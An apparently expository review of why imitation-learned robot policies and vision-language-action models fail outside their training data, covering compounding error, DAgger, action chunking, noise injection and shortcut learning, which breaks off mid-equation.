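# How learned robot policies fail outside their training data, and how high-stakes uses guard against it

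## Learned robot policies and the limits of their training data

A learned robot policy is a function, today usually a neural network, that turns what a robot senses into its next actions. Engineers often train such policies by imitation learning. People perform a task, typically by operating the robot remotely, while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's commands. Each recorded performance is called a demonstration. Training then adjusts the network until its output resembles the recorded commands. This method suits tasks that are hard to write down as rules, such as folding clothes or making coffee. But the demonstrations cover only a certain range of situations, some often and some rarely. These situations and their frequencies make up the training distribution. A robot at work meets other situations, and any difference between those and the training distribution is called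 a distribution shift. A policy may respond to such a shift with movements that nobody intended.

### From demonstrations to a policy

Suppose an operator steers a robot arm through a hundred demonstrations of putting a cup on a shelf. All of them take place in daylight, with the cup at various spots on the left half of a table and the shelf at the same height. Ten times a second, a computer records an observation (the camera images and the arm's joint positions) and an action (the operator's command). If each demonstration lasts twenty seconds, this produces 20,000 pairs of observation and action.

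The simplest way to use these pairs is behaviour cloning, which treats the job as ordinary supervised prediction: given the observation, predict the action that the person took. For $N$ pairs $(o_i, a_i)$ and a policy $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable weights $\theta$, training looks for the weights

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D\big(a_i,\, \pi_\theta(o_i)\big)$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two actions are, for instance by their squared difference. The sum runs over recorded pairs and nothing else. Two networks can therefore reach the same average error and still command quite different movements when the cup stands on the right half of the table, because no term of the sum refers to that half. A network may well do something sensible there, but a low average error is no evidence that it will.

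Even within the range of the recordings, the average error is an imperfect guide to how well the policy does the task. Doshi, Bagatella and Coros (2024), in *Problem Space Transformations for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation in Behavioural Cloning*, call the training loss a proxy for this reason. A one-centimetre error adds the same amount to the loss whether the arm is crossing empty air or about to release the cup at the edge of the shelf, and the release takes up only a few of the two hundred moments in each demonstration.

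Once trained, the policy takes the operator's place. It receives the current images and joint positions and outputs an action, the arm moves, the cameras deliver new images, and the cycle repeats several times a second. Roboticists call this closed-loop execution because the robot's actions change what it observes next. A single attempt, from start to finish, is called a rollout. Many current policies predict a short sequence of actions at once, called an action chunk, and the robot carries out part of it before the policy computes another. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, explains that large networks are slow, and chunking lets one pass through the network cover many control steps. However, the robot then acts for a short period without feedback. If somebody nudges the cup while the arm is carrying out a chunk,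 the arm may keep reaching for where the cup was.

### Diffusion policies and vision-language-action models

When one operator picks up a cup by the handle and another by the rim, a network that minimises squared error over both sets of recordings tends towards the average of the two, which may be a point with nothing to grip. *Hyper-DP3* (2026) describes this as mode averaging and notes that it can make behaviour unsafe as well as clumsy. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to avoid it. During training, the computer adds random noise to a demonstrated action sequence, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy sequence and the images. To act, the robot starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each of several steps, until a usable action sequence remains. One random start may lead to the handle and another to the rim,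 so the policy can represent both grasps without blending them. Chi and colleagues used ten such steps on their physical robots, which took about a tenth of a second on a single graphics card, fast enough to replan during the task. However, a diffusion policy still learns only from recorded pairs, so it does not fill gaps in the recordings.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts from a network pretrained to relate images to text, using large general collections of both, and adds a component that outputs robot actions. *Rho* (2026), for example, takes several camera views, a written instruction and the robot's state, and generates a chunk of future actions. *ActionCache* (2026) divides VLAs into those that predict actions one after another as discrete tokens, much as a language model produces words, and those that generate a whole chunk from noise. The second group uses diffusion or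 a close relative, flow matching, in which the network learns the direction and speed that carry random noise towards a demonstrated chunk. *ScaleVLA* (2026), a flow-matching model with 552 billion parameters, turns noise into a chunk in four steps. In one of its configurations, it predicts sixteen actions and the robot executes eight before replanning. Its training adjusts only the action component, not the vision-language network. A VLA trained this way draws on two very different bodies of data. The general collection may include thousands of photographs of wine glasses, but if no demonstration includes one, the action component has no example of how to grip it.

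### Kinds of shift

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) classifies changes to a task by whether they alter the images the policy receives, the instruction, or the movement an expert would make. One change can alter several of these. The same categories are useful for the cup example, with the addition of shifts that the robot itself causes.

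| Kind of shift | Example with the cup | Change in the policy's input | Does the right movement change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | A lamp replaces daylight | Images | No |
| Object | A wine glass replaces the cup | Images, often the wording too | Yes, the grip |
| Layout | The shelf is higher | Images | Yes, the path of the arm |
| Instruction | "Put the mug up there" replaces "put the cup on the shelf" | Wording | No |
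| Physical dynamics | The cup is full | Little or none | Yes, slower and level |
| The robot's own errors | The gripper stops two centimetres to the left of where the operator would have stopped | Images and joint positions | Yes, a correction |

Under the new lamp, the demonstrated movement would still work, and the policy only has to produce it from images that look different. A higher shelf is harder because it requires a movement that no demonstration contains, even if the cameras show the shelf clearly.

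The full cup raises a different problem. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, distinguish two kinds of shift, as statisticians do. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and correct output stays the same, as with the new lamp. In a concept shift, the relation itself changes, for instance because something important that the model does not observe has changed. If the cup is opaque and the cameras view it from the side, the images and joint positions before the lift are the same whether the cup is empty or full, but the right way to lift it differs. A policy that uses only these observations cannot make the right movement in both cases, and more demonstrations with the same sensors would not help. The robot would need another measurement, such as the force at its wrist.

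The taxonomy of Gao and colleagues does not cover the shift in the last row, because it defines a visual change by the images at the start of the task and the robot creates this shift during the rollout. A slightly wrong movement puts the gripper where the operator never had it, so the next observation is a little unusual and the next prediction may be worse. This process is known as compounding error. Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewind-IL*, point out that a policy in this state often continues to output actions that look plausible from moment to moment while the task makes no progress.

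A shift can also occur when nothing in the scene is new. If one demonstration in ten used a glass and a household owns almost nothing else, the policy has examples of every object it meets, but the rare case has become the usual one. Sinha and colleagues give a similar example of a household robot that engineers train for the best average performance over ten chores. The robot ends up weak at sweeping, which is most of what some users ask for, so the laboratory's average, though correct, is of little use to them. Conditions also vary less within a task than across a shuffled training set. A robot that starts work under an unfamiliar lamp will probably finish under it, so an error caused by the lighting can recur at every step of the rollout.

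### Why "out of distribution" is a matter of degree

Engineers call a situation out of distribution (OOD) if the training data do not represent it, or barely do. Sinha and colleagues observe that no precise definition is generally accepted. The formal definitions all need a threshold that somebody has to choose. Doshi and colleagues estimate how densely the demonstrations cover each possible state and count a state as in distribution if the density $\Omega(x)$ is at least some value $\varepsilon$. In *Out-of-Distribution Recovery with Object-Centric Keypoint Inverse Policy for Visuomotor Imitation Learning*, Gao, Li and Figueroa (2024) compare whole distributions instead. They call test conditions OOD when the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, exceeds a threshold. The first definition can classify a single cup position, while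 the second applies to a set of observations.

Where to draw the boundary of the training distribution is a partly arbitrary choice. As the light over the table is dimmed, the images drift gradually away from the recorded ones, and no particular setting of the dimmer marks the border. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, make this argument about the brightness of photographs and add that, with data as complex as images, only the training examples themselves are indisputably in distribution. For a robot, it may be more useful to ask how many training examples are similar to the situation it faces. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, notes that a situation can fall within the range of the training data but in a region where examples are too sparse to support reliable behaviour. An example is a cup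 at the far corner of the left half of the table, where the operator placed it only once.

The answer also depends on which features one compares. The lamp changes almost every pixel but leaves the positions of the cup, gripper and shelf unchanged. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) proposes to count only changes that affect the task, so that a robot avoiding obstacles would disregard new colours but register a denser arrangement of obstacles. The choice of coordinates matters too. If the cup is moved thirty centimetres to the right, no demonstration contains its new position relative to the robot's base, but the final approach to the cup can be the same as before relative to the gripper. Doshi and colleagues therefore express states and actions relative to the gripper, so that situations far apart in the room coincide in the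 data. This does not remove every difference, because the shelf has not moved with the cup. The policy also needs the shelf's position relative to the gripper, and once the arm has lifted the cup, the path from there to the shelf may still be new.

### Unfamiliar situations and failed ones

It is tempting to treat "out of distribution" as another name for "about to fail". The two come apart in both directions. A policy may put the cup on the shelf without trouble although the table has a new cloth. It may also drop an ordinary cup in an ordinary place because the handle was slightly wet, or because the one position it handles badly happens to lie among the demonstrated ones. Guérin and colleagues make the distinction exact for a network $f$ that classifies images. They define its scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct,

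$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

where $\Omega(x)$ now stands for the true answer. This set depends on the particular network, while the training distribution does not, so two networks with the same training data can have different scopes.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) counts an attempt at a task, or rollout, as failed if the robot does not complete the task within a set number of steps. One poor action does not necessarily cause failure, because the policy may correct it at the next step. The paper also notes that a policy can often cope with a brief departure from its training data. Several odd observations in a row are more worrying. An alarm that reacts only to unfamiliarity will stop the robot for a new but harmless tablecloth, and will miss a handle that looks familiar but is too wet to grip.

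Engineers also use a third boundary, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions under which the designers intend a system to work. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which deals with aircraft landing, distinguishes this domain from the other two boundaries. If the maker of the cup robot ruled out hot liquids, a cup of hot tea would be outside this domain even if some demonstrations included one and the policy would probably manage it.

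### Irreversible failure

A score that records only success or failure gives the robot zero whether it puts a cup on the wrong shelf, drops it, or spills hot tea over somebody's hand. It doesn't distinguish irreversible failures, whose harm no later action by the robot or a person can undo, from failures that can be corrected.

Misplacing the cup is reversible, since the robot or its owner can pick it up again in a few seconds. Breaking it is, strictly speaking, irreversible because nobody can restore the cup, but the owner can buy another at a known and modest price. An injury may do permanent damage to something that cannot be replaced. A failure can therefore be irreversible without being severe, and the uses that call for the strictest safeguards are those where a single failure can be both.

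The outcome of a policy's mistake also depends on the circumstances. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone, for which overlooking a distant bird is less likely to cause a collision than overlooking a nearby tree. Similarly, a slipped grip is harmless just above the table but may cause an injury above a child's head. The chance to prevent harm can also end before the harm occurs. If the gripper opens when most of the cup is over the edge of the shelf, the arm may have no time to catch the cup, even though it is still whole.

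The next sections cover how a small error grows over a rollout, what policies pick up from their demonstrations, and how researchers measure distribution shift on physical robots. Later sections consider how much evidence is enough when harm is irreversible, and what detection, human handover, automatic stops and recovery can add. The last section before the conclusions covers surgery, where all of these have to work together on a patient.

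## How small action errors carry a robot away from its demonstrations

Compounding error begins when a slightly wrong movement leads to an unfamiliar observation, which may lead to a worse movement. How far the robot drifts depends on two things that the training error doesn't measure: whether the policy can recover from a mistake, and whether the arm and the objects amplify or dampen a small error.

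### One mistake and the steps after it

In a 2010 analysis, Ross and Bagnell treat each action as a choice from a fixed set, such as left, right or stop, so the policy either matches the expert or makes a mistake. Suppose it makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while it is in states that the expert visits. If a mistake spoiled only its own step, the expected number of spoiled steps in a task of $T$ steps would be $T\varepsilon$.

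Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, explain why the cost can be much higher. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. A policy that is lost from then on pays for all the remaining $T-t+1$ steps, which gives an expected cost of

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \;\le\; \min\{T,\ \varepsilon T^2\}$$

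Suppose $T = 50$, which is five seconds at ten commands a second, and $\varepsilon = 0.001$. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the policy would lose an average of 0.05 steps per rollout. The bound is 2.5, and the sum is about 1.25. About 95 rollouts in 100 contain no mistake, while the other five lose roughly half their steps on average. Doubling the task length doubles the first figure to 0.10 but nearly quadruples the sum, to 4.9.

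The quadratic growth comes from assuming that the policy never recovers from a mistake. If it could get back to the demonstrated path within five steps of any mistake, the expected number of steps off the path would be roughly 50 × 0.001 × 5 = 0.25. Behaviour cloning gives little reason to expect such recovery, because the demonstrations don't show how to return to the path if the operator never left it.

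A better learning method doesn't remove the problem in general. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that for any learner there is some task on which its expected shortfall is at least of the order of $|\mathcal{S}|T^2/N$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of possible states, $T$ is the task length and $N$ is the number of demonstrations. The training data don't show what the expert would do in a state that never came up, or where each action would lead, and in the tasks used for the proof, reaching such a state adds heavily to the shortfall. If the learner is given the effect of every action in every state, and the expert always acts the same way in the same state, they can improve the dependence on task length from $T^2$ to $T^{3/2}$.

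### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects the missing examples:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let this policy control the robot, and record the observations it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.
3. Ask the expert which action they would take at each of these observations.
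4. Add the answers to the existing data, train a new policy on all of it, and return to step 2.

When the gripper stops two centimetres too far left, the operator supplies the command "move right", and the next policy trains on that correction. Each round adds observations from the latest policy, so the training data gradually includes more of the situations the robot actually reaches.

Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound also applies to learners that can query the expert during training, so DAgger cannot beat behaviour cloning in the worst case. Mistakes are hard to repair in that worst case, but a robot arm above a table can usually move back two centimetres, so the expert's extra labels may help it a great deal.

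The method has practical drawbacks. In step 2, a policy that its designers know is unreliable controls a physical machine, and in step 3, a person has to give commands to an arm that doesn't respond to them. In some later versions, covered in the section on human handover, a person takes over the controls during the run.

### When no action is exactly right

Most arm commands are continuous. If the operator moved the gripper by 10 mm and the policy moves it by 10.2 mm, this is a mistake under the menu analysis, although the difference may be harmless. A policy for continuous actions is almost never exactly right, so $\varepsilon$ is close to 1 and the bound shows only that the cost is at most $T$.

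*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates this with a function of one variable whose slope never exceeds 1. A learner given $n$ exact samples can reduce its typical error to about $1/n$, yet its probability of giving the exact value at other points can remain zero.

The more reassuring results on imitation therefore don't carry over easily to robots. Foster and colleagues (2024), cited by Simchowitz and colleagues, showed that training with the log loss, the usual loss for predicting words, can in some situations remove the penalty for long tasks. Their work assumes that the learner can match the expert's choices in a sense that is feasible for words or chess moves. A VLA that outputs actions as discrete tokens still makes a small error when it rounds a movement to the nearest token, and Simchowitz and colleagues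 point out that such errors can compound too.

With continuous actions, one has to track how the size of an error changes over time. If the gripper starts 1 mm off and the deviation shrinks to 0.9 times its size at each of 50 steps, about 0.005 mm remains. If it grows by a factor of 1.1 at each step, it reaches about 117 mm. A real policy also makes new errors as it runs. If it adds a 1 mm error at every step, always in the same direction, the total levels off just below 10 mm with the factor of 0.9 but passes one metre with the factor of 1.1.

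### Stable systems and unstable imitators

One might expect exponential growth only in systems that are precarious to begin with, such as a pole balanced on a fingertip. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that it can also occur in systems that settle down by themselves. Their notion of stability compares two runs of the same system, with states $x_t$ and $x'_t$ and commands $u_t$ and $u'_t$. The system is stable if there are constants $C \ge 1$ and $\rho < 1$ such that

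$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\| \;\le\; C\rho^{t}\|x_1-x'_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{t-k}\|u_k-u'_k\|$$

The analysis assumes that the effect of any difference in the starting position or in a command fades exponentially, both when the system runs alone (open loop) and when the expert controls it (closed loop). The expert and the physics are smooth and free of randomness. The learner sees $n$ demonstrations but doesn't know the physics and cannot experiment.

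Under these generous conditions, there are families of tasks on which a learner can reduce its average error at the expert's states to a small value $\epsilon_n$. Yet for any method that returns a "simple" policy, at least one task in the family produces an execution error of at least

$$C_2 \min\{1.05^{T}\epsilon_n,\ 1/(ML^2)\}$$

Here, a simple policy has no memory, its average action varies smoothly with the current state, and its randomness, if any, is the same in every state. $C_2$ is a constant, and $L$ and $M$ limit how steeply and how abruptly the average action can change. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 11 for 50 steps and about 17,000 for 200, though the second term caps the total. The result applies to any learning method that never interacts with the system, including behaviour cloning and methods that infer the expert's goals or learn from recorded costs.

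The proof rests on two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. The state has two coordinates, $p$ and $q$. For one choice of the paper's parameter, the next values without any control are:

| | Next $p$ | Next $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| System A | $1.4p + 0.6q$ | $-0.6p + 0.2q$ |
| System B | $-0.9p + 0.6q$ | $0.2q$ |

Both systems return to zero if left alone. System A does so because a positive $p$ drives $q$ down, and a negative $q$ then pulls $p$ back. In the relevant demonstrations, $p$ is always zero, and the experts for both systems issue the same command, which subtracts $0.6q$ from the next $p$. If $p$ were not zero, the expert for A would also subtract $1.4p$, while the expert for B would also add $0.9p$.

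A smooth learner that copies the demonstrated command cancels the term $0.6q$ and with it the coupling that kept system A stable. It must also react to $p$ in some way, say by adding $ap$, but has no data from which to choose $a$. The next $p$ is then $(1.4+a)p$ in system A and $(-0.9+a)p$ in system B. The best compromise is $a = -0.25$, which gives factors of 1.15 and −1.15, so an error in $p$ grows by 15 per cent per step whichever system is the real one. Over 50 steps, it would grow about a thousandfold if nothing stopped it. Any other value of $a$ makes one of the systems worse. Doing nothing would be safe, but it would not imitate the expert. (The full construction adds a region where the expert's action is hard to learn exactly, which supplies the first small error in $p$.)

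### What escapes the exponential bound

A policy with memory can do better in this example because it can try a command, observe how $p$ responds and work out which system it is in. Simchowitz and colleagues also describe a one-dimensional system that multiplies its state at each step by either $\rho$ or $-\rho$, where $\rho$ is now greater than 1 and the learner doesn't know the sign. A policy that cancels one possibility on odd steps and the other on even steps brings the state to zero within two steps, without needing to learn the sign. Abrupt changes of action can also limit the growth, as can randomness that varies with the state, which a diffusion policy can represent.

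In simulations of the difficult system, ordinary behaviour cloning drifted badly. A diffusion policy drifted less, and one that executed chunks of four or eight actions did better still. The expert here has only one way of acting, so this advantage is different from the one in the previous section, where a diffusion policy avoided blending two ways of gripping a cup. The cloned policy's rollouts got worse during training even as its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Over long runs, random commands did better than every learned policy, because the effect of a random push soon fades in a stable system.

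Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system is unstable without control, no method can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case from expert demonstrations alone, however complex its policy. Different data can help. If the expert stabilises the system and the demonstrated states spread smoothly in all directions instead of lying along a thin path, a smooth behaviour-cloned policy with a small enough training error avoids exponential growth. The bound on its execution error then grows only linearly with $T$. In the example above, a few demonstrations with $p$ away from zero would have shown the learner how to react.

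### Executing actions in chunks

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) studies two remedies that engineers already use. One is to execute actions in chunks, without feedback during each chunk. This can help because, in the example with $p$ and $q$, the policy's own reaction to the error caused the damage. During a chunk, the policy doesn't react, so a stable system can shrink the deviation. The lack of feedback still has the drawback described in the previous section, that the arm may keep reaching for where the cup was.

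Suppose each new plan doubles the current deviation, and the system then reduces it by 10 per cent per step. If the policy replans at every step, the deviation grows by a factor of 1.8 each time. If it replans every seven steps, the deviation shrinks slightly over each cycle, because $2 \times 0.9^7 \approx 0.96$. If the system instead magnified deviations by 10 per cent per step, they would nearly double over those seven steps before the policy could respond.

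Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. The physical system must be stable in open loop, and the learned policy must be stable when paired with the dynamics model its chunks imply, even if that model is inaccurate. If the chunks are long enough, the execution error then stays within a constant factor of the training error, however long the task is. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of quantities such as $C$, but it rises sharply as $\rho$ approaches 1.

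To benefit from chunking, the robot must execute the chunk as well as predict it. Zhang and colleagues trained policies on 100 demonstrations of a simulated tool-hanging task, with complete information about the state. Executing slightly longer chunks greatly raised the success rate, while the length of the predicted sequence had much less effect. On a simulated two-legged runner, chunking was disastrous because a running body isn't stable without feedback.

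In many robot arms, the policy sends a target position for the gripper and a fast low-level controller drives the arm towards it, so the effect of a small nudge to the arm fades. However, the controller corrects only the arm. If a cup slips in the gripper, the arm still reaches its target with the cup at the wrong angle.

Stability may not be the main reason chunking works, either. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, offer several other explanations. A chunk can reproduce habits that depend on what the demonstrator did earlier, which a policy that sees only the present cannot. The later actions in a chunk also rest on an older observation, so the policy's latest errors influence them less. The network also learns several relations between observations and actions at once, which has an effect similar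 to combining several models. In simulation and on real robots, Lazzati and colleagues matched the performance of chunking without using chunks. Policies that acted on delayed observations exceeded it in many settings.

### Adding noise to the demonstrations

For systems that are not stable in open loop, Zhang and colleagues recommend changing the data. While the expert performs the task, a computer adds a small random disturbance to each command before the robot executes it. The disturbance pushes the robot slightly off course, and the expert's following commands show how to return. With noise level $\sigma$ and random vector $z_t$, the system evolves as

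$$\tilde{x}_{t+1} = f(\tilde{x}_t,\ \pi^*(\tilde{x}_t) + \sigma z_t)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert and $f$ the physics. The computer records the expert's intended command $\pi^*(\tilde{x}_t)$ without the noise. In the simulated runner, policies that learned from the noisy commands failed badly, whereas large disturbances with clean labels improved performance.

This random noise covers the right states because it enters the system through the commands, as a policy's errors do. The noise pushes the robot furthest in the directions where errors grow fastest, so those directions get the most examples. Few examples cover the directions where errors die out, but the policy doesn't need many there.

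The training set should also keep some undisturbed demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues show that adding noise to every demonstration shifts the demonstrated path slightly, and on some tasks this leaves an error that more data of the same kind cannot remove. For an equal mix of clean and disturbed runs, they bound the execution error by a multiple of $T/\sigma^2$ times the training error. The bound requires that the expert can stabilise the system, that the physics and the policies are smooth, and that $\sigma$ stays below a limit that depends on that smoothness.

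In the runner experiments, this method performed about as well as DAgger, although the expert supplied all the data in one session and never saw the learned policy act. It also matched DART, an earlier method that fits the noise to the learner's errors. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger and DART sometimes did worse than plain noise, partly because the early policies moved so poorly that their rollouts were of little use. Zhang and colleagues caution that equal noise in all directions may be unsuitable for highly dexterous work. A person threading a needle under such noise might keep failing, so the recording would contain few successes.

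### Stability measured in simulated tasks

The guarantee for chunking depends on errors shrinking while a chunk runs. Goyal, an independent researcher, tested this on twelve simulated manipulation tasks in a 2026 preprint, *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*. At many thousands of states, Goyal added a random error, about as large as the policy's usual prediction error, to the translation part of one action. Goyal then replayed the remaining actions unchanged and measured how quickly the run diverged from an undisturbed one, normally over 24 steps.

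A state counted as stable if the deviation shrank fast enough to at least halve over the window, and as unstable if it grew fast enough to at least double. States where the change was slower or statistically unclear counted as unresolved. The shares for four of the tasks, at states from the demonstrations, were as follows.

| Task | Stable, 24 steps | Unresolved, 24 steps | Unstable, 24 steps | Stable, 8 steps | Unstable, 8 steps |
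|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0.0% | 78.9% | 21.1% | 0.0% | 69.7% |
| Tool hang | 1.4% | 67.4% | 31.3% | 1.2% | 65.6% |
| Coffee | 5.5% | 76.1% | 18.4% | 5.2% | 42.0% |
| Open cabinet | 1.2% | 95.6% | 3.2% | 2.3% | 74.4% |

Across all twelve tasks, including states that the policies reached, the stable share never exceeded 5.5 per cent in the 24-step window or 7 per cent in the 8-step window. The unstable share depended heavily on the window, because deviations typically grew in the first few steps and then levelled off. Most demonstrated states were unstable over eight steps in ten of the twelve tasks, but over 24 steps in none.

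The early growth doesn't by itself contradict the theory, because the constant $C$ in the definition of stability may be larger than 1, which permits a temporary increase. Part of the rise could also be the arm completing the disturbed movement, since a controller may need several steps to reach a new target. But the definition requires the deviation to shrink afterwards, and it seldom clearly shrank within 24 steps. A slower decay would still satisfy the definition, but it would help little when a policy executes eight actions at a time.

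Replanning at every step often stopped an error from growing, but almost never made it clearly shrink instead. When Goyal repeated the test with this replanning, he found only 3 to 88 clearly stable states per task, out of hundreds or more. The diffusion policies in these tests had learned from ordinary demonstrations without added disturbances, so the result fits the argument of Zhang and colleagues that policies need separate examples to learn recovery. It doesn't show that chunks are better than replanning, since Goyal measured how a single error spread, not whether the task succeeded.

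Error growth also varied within each task, whereas the theory uses a single $\rho$ for the whole system. Some of this variation showed in the robot's sensor readings. Goyal trained a network to distinguish unstable from stable states using camera images and the robot's readings of its own position. For demonstrated states and states the policy visited, where there were enough examples to test, the network ranked an unstable state above a stable one 63 to 94 per cent of the time, depending on the task. Some of these figures are based on a few dozen stable examples or fewer.

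### From the bounds to a physical arm

None of these bounds gives the failure rate of a particular robot. The lower bounds show that a bad system exists within a family, but a given arm with a given cup may tolerate errors much better. Most current policies also fall outside the class of simple policies because they use diffusion or action chunks. The theorems guaranteeing that simple cloning or added noise will work for continuous actions assume smooth physics, but contact is abrupt, and lowering a cup's path by a millimetre can make it hit the edge of a shelf and stop.

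Real tasks also have tolerances, which the formulas for average error leave out. Suppose the cup may be up to 20 mm off when the gripper opens. An error of 1 mm that grows by 10 per cent per step passes this limit at step 32. If better training halves the initial error, it passes the limit at step 39, which is seven steps later, or 0.7 seconds at ten commands a second. If errors instead shrink by 10 per cent per step, a new 1 mm error at every step never adds up to more than 10 mm, so the cup stays within tolerance however long the task lasts.

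The theory is more useful for deciding what to test and what data to collect. Low error on held-out demonstrations is weak evidence that a policy will complete a long task, since doubling the duration from five seconds to ten may much more than double the failure rate. An engineer can push the arm slightly off course at different stages of the task and see whether it returns, which a test on recorded data cannot show. Where it doesn't return, examples of recovery will probably help more than another hundred flawless demonstrations. The same push may be harmless in free space but serious when the gripper is touching something fragile, which is one reason prediction error is a poor guide to safety in surgery.

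## What policies pick up from demonstrations, and what broader training changes

A robot can also fail without drifting, by moving smoothly and accurately to the wrong place. This can happen when the policy relies on a cue that accompanied the right action in the demonstrations but no longer does. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut. Suppose the operator in the cup example always stood the cup on a blue coaster. "Reach for the cup" and "reach for the coaster" then give the same commands in all 20,000 recorded pairs, so the training loss cannot distinguish the two rules. The network may learn either rule or a mixture of them. If somebody later puts the cup down beside the coaster, the gripper may miss the cup. Testing on held-out demonstrations would not reveal the problem, because the cup is on the coaster in those too.

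### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that learns from video of the whole cabin can predict braking very well from this light. But braking causes the light to come on, so once the network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, and the car may never brake for a pedestrian. A network whose camera doesn't show the dashboard has less information, but it may drive better because it has to predict braking from the road.

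De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect by adding the previous action to the input of policies for Atari games and simple control tasks. Policies with this input generally did worse once they were in control. In smooth behaviour, the next action usually resembles the last one, so copying it fits the recordings well. Likewise, a policy that receives a robot arm's recent movements can reach a low error by continuing them, and an arm that has paused may then stay paused.

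More recordings of the same kind don't help, because the light comes on with the braking in every one. De Haan and colleagues trained a network that could work with any selection of its inputs. They then looked for the right selection by running the network with different ones, or by asking an expert what to do in situations where different selections led to different actions. Like DAgger, this method needs information that the original demonstrations don't contain.

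### Objects and their usual places

A robot that follows instructions can learn to rely on an object's usual location as a shortcut. If the mug is always on the left during training, the word "mug" is enough to predict a movement to the left. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, built a simulated task to break this link between object and location. An arm faces a table with an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a marker pen, and the instruction names one of them to grasp. The grasping movement is nearly the same for every object, so the scores distinguish choosing the wrong object from grasping poorly.

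In their sharpest test, the table had five small regions, each 4 by 6 cm. Each object appeared in three regions during training and in the other two during testing, so the policy had trained on every object and every region, and only the pairings of object and region in the test were new. The policy was SmolVLA, a small VLA with 450 million parameters, and each result is based on 100 attempts.

| Outcome | Pairings from training | Held-out pairings |
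|---|---|---|
| Arm grasped the requested object | 44% | 0% |
| Arm grasped any object | 57% | 31% |
| Gripper finished within 5 cm of the requested object | 100% | 2% |

Each object could be in any of three places, so the policy must have used the images to pick the right one 100 per cent of the time. It seems to have learned to choose among three familiar places for each object, rather than learning a general rule for finding a mug.

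Emukpere and colleagues also trained policies on scenes with increasingly varied object placement, until the shortcut was useless, but the policies still didn't learn the intended rule. When each object stayed in its own small region, SmolVLA succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts. This fell to about 40 per cent with larger regions, and to 2 per cent with objects anywhere on a 35 by 50 cm surface, where location doesn't predict the object at all. In this last setting, increasing the data from 10,000 to 100,000 demonstrations brought SmolVLA no improvement. π0.5, a VLA from the US company Physical Intelligence with about eight times as many parameters, improved only from 4 to 6 per cent.

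Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the policies can still grasp but no longer select the right object. The held-out pairings support this better than the random placements do. Under random placement, SmolVLA also grasped objects less often, with the share of attempts in which it grasped anything falling from 98 to 12 per cent. Even with a single object on the table, and so nothing to select, it succeeded only 15 per cent of the time, so it already had trouble locating an object precisely. The researchers trained only the action component of π0.5, and training more of the network might have improved its results.

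### Information that the arm does not follow

When an arm returns to an object's old place, the network might be unable to locate the object in the image, or it might have that information but act on something else. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, distinguished between these explanations using LIBERO, a common set of simulated household tasks.

When the requested object was swapped with another one in the scene, five of six VLAs closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had stood in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the requested object in its new position in 42 of 200 attempts.

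Next, they left the scene as it was and asked for a different object. SmolVLA and two other models still moved the arm to the location for the scene's original task, so the new instruction had little effect. π0.5 and two related models did respond to the instruction, but mostly by moving the arm to where the requested object had stood in its own training scenes.

Inside π0.5, the network's attention from an object's name to the image did follow the object to its new position. Zhang, Li and colleagues then blocked, one at a time, two routes by which the instruction influences the action. In the image route, the words affect how the network processes each part of the picture, and the action component reads the result. In the direct route, the action component reads the words themselves. Under the stricter count used for this test, the unmodified π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts.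 Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. When the objects stood in their usual places, the policy reached them in 199 of 200 attempts even without the direct route, so an ordinary test would not have shown that this route could reduce success.

These measurements suggest a correction. π0.5 uses flow matching, so at each step from noise to action chunk, a computer can calculate the predicted velocity $v$ both as usual and with one route blocked. The differences give each route's contribution:

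$$v_g = v - v_{\text{image route blocked}}, \qquad v_d = v - v_{\text{direct route blocked}}$$

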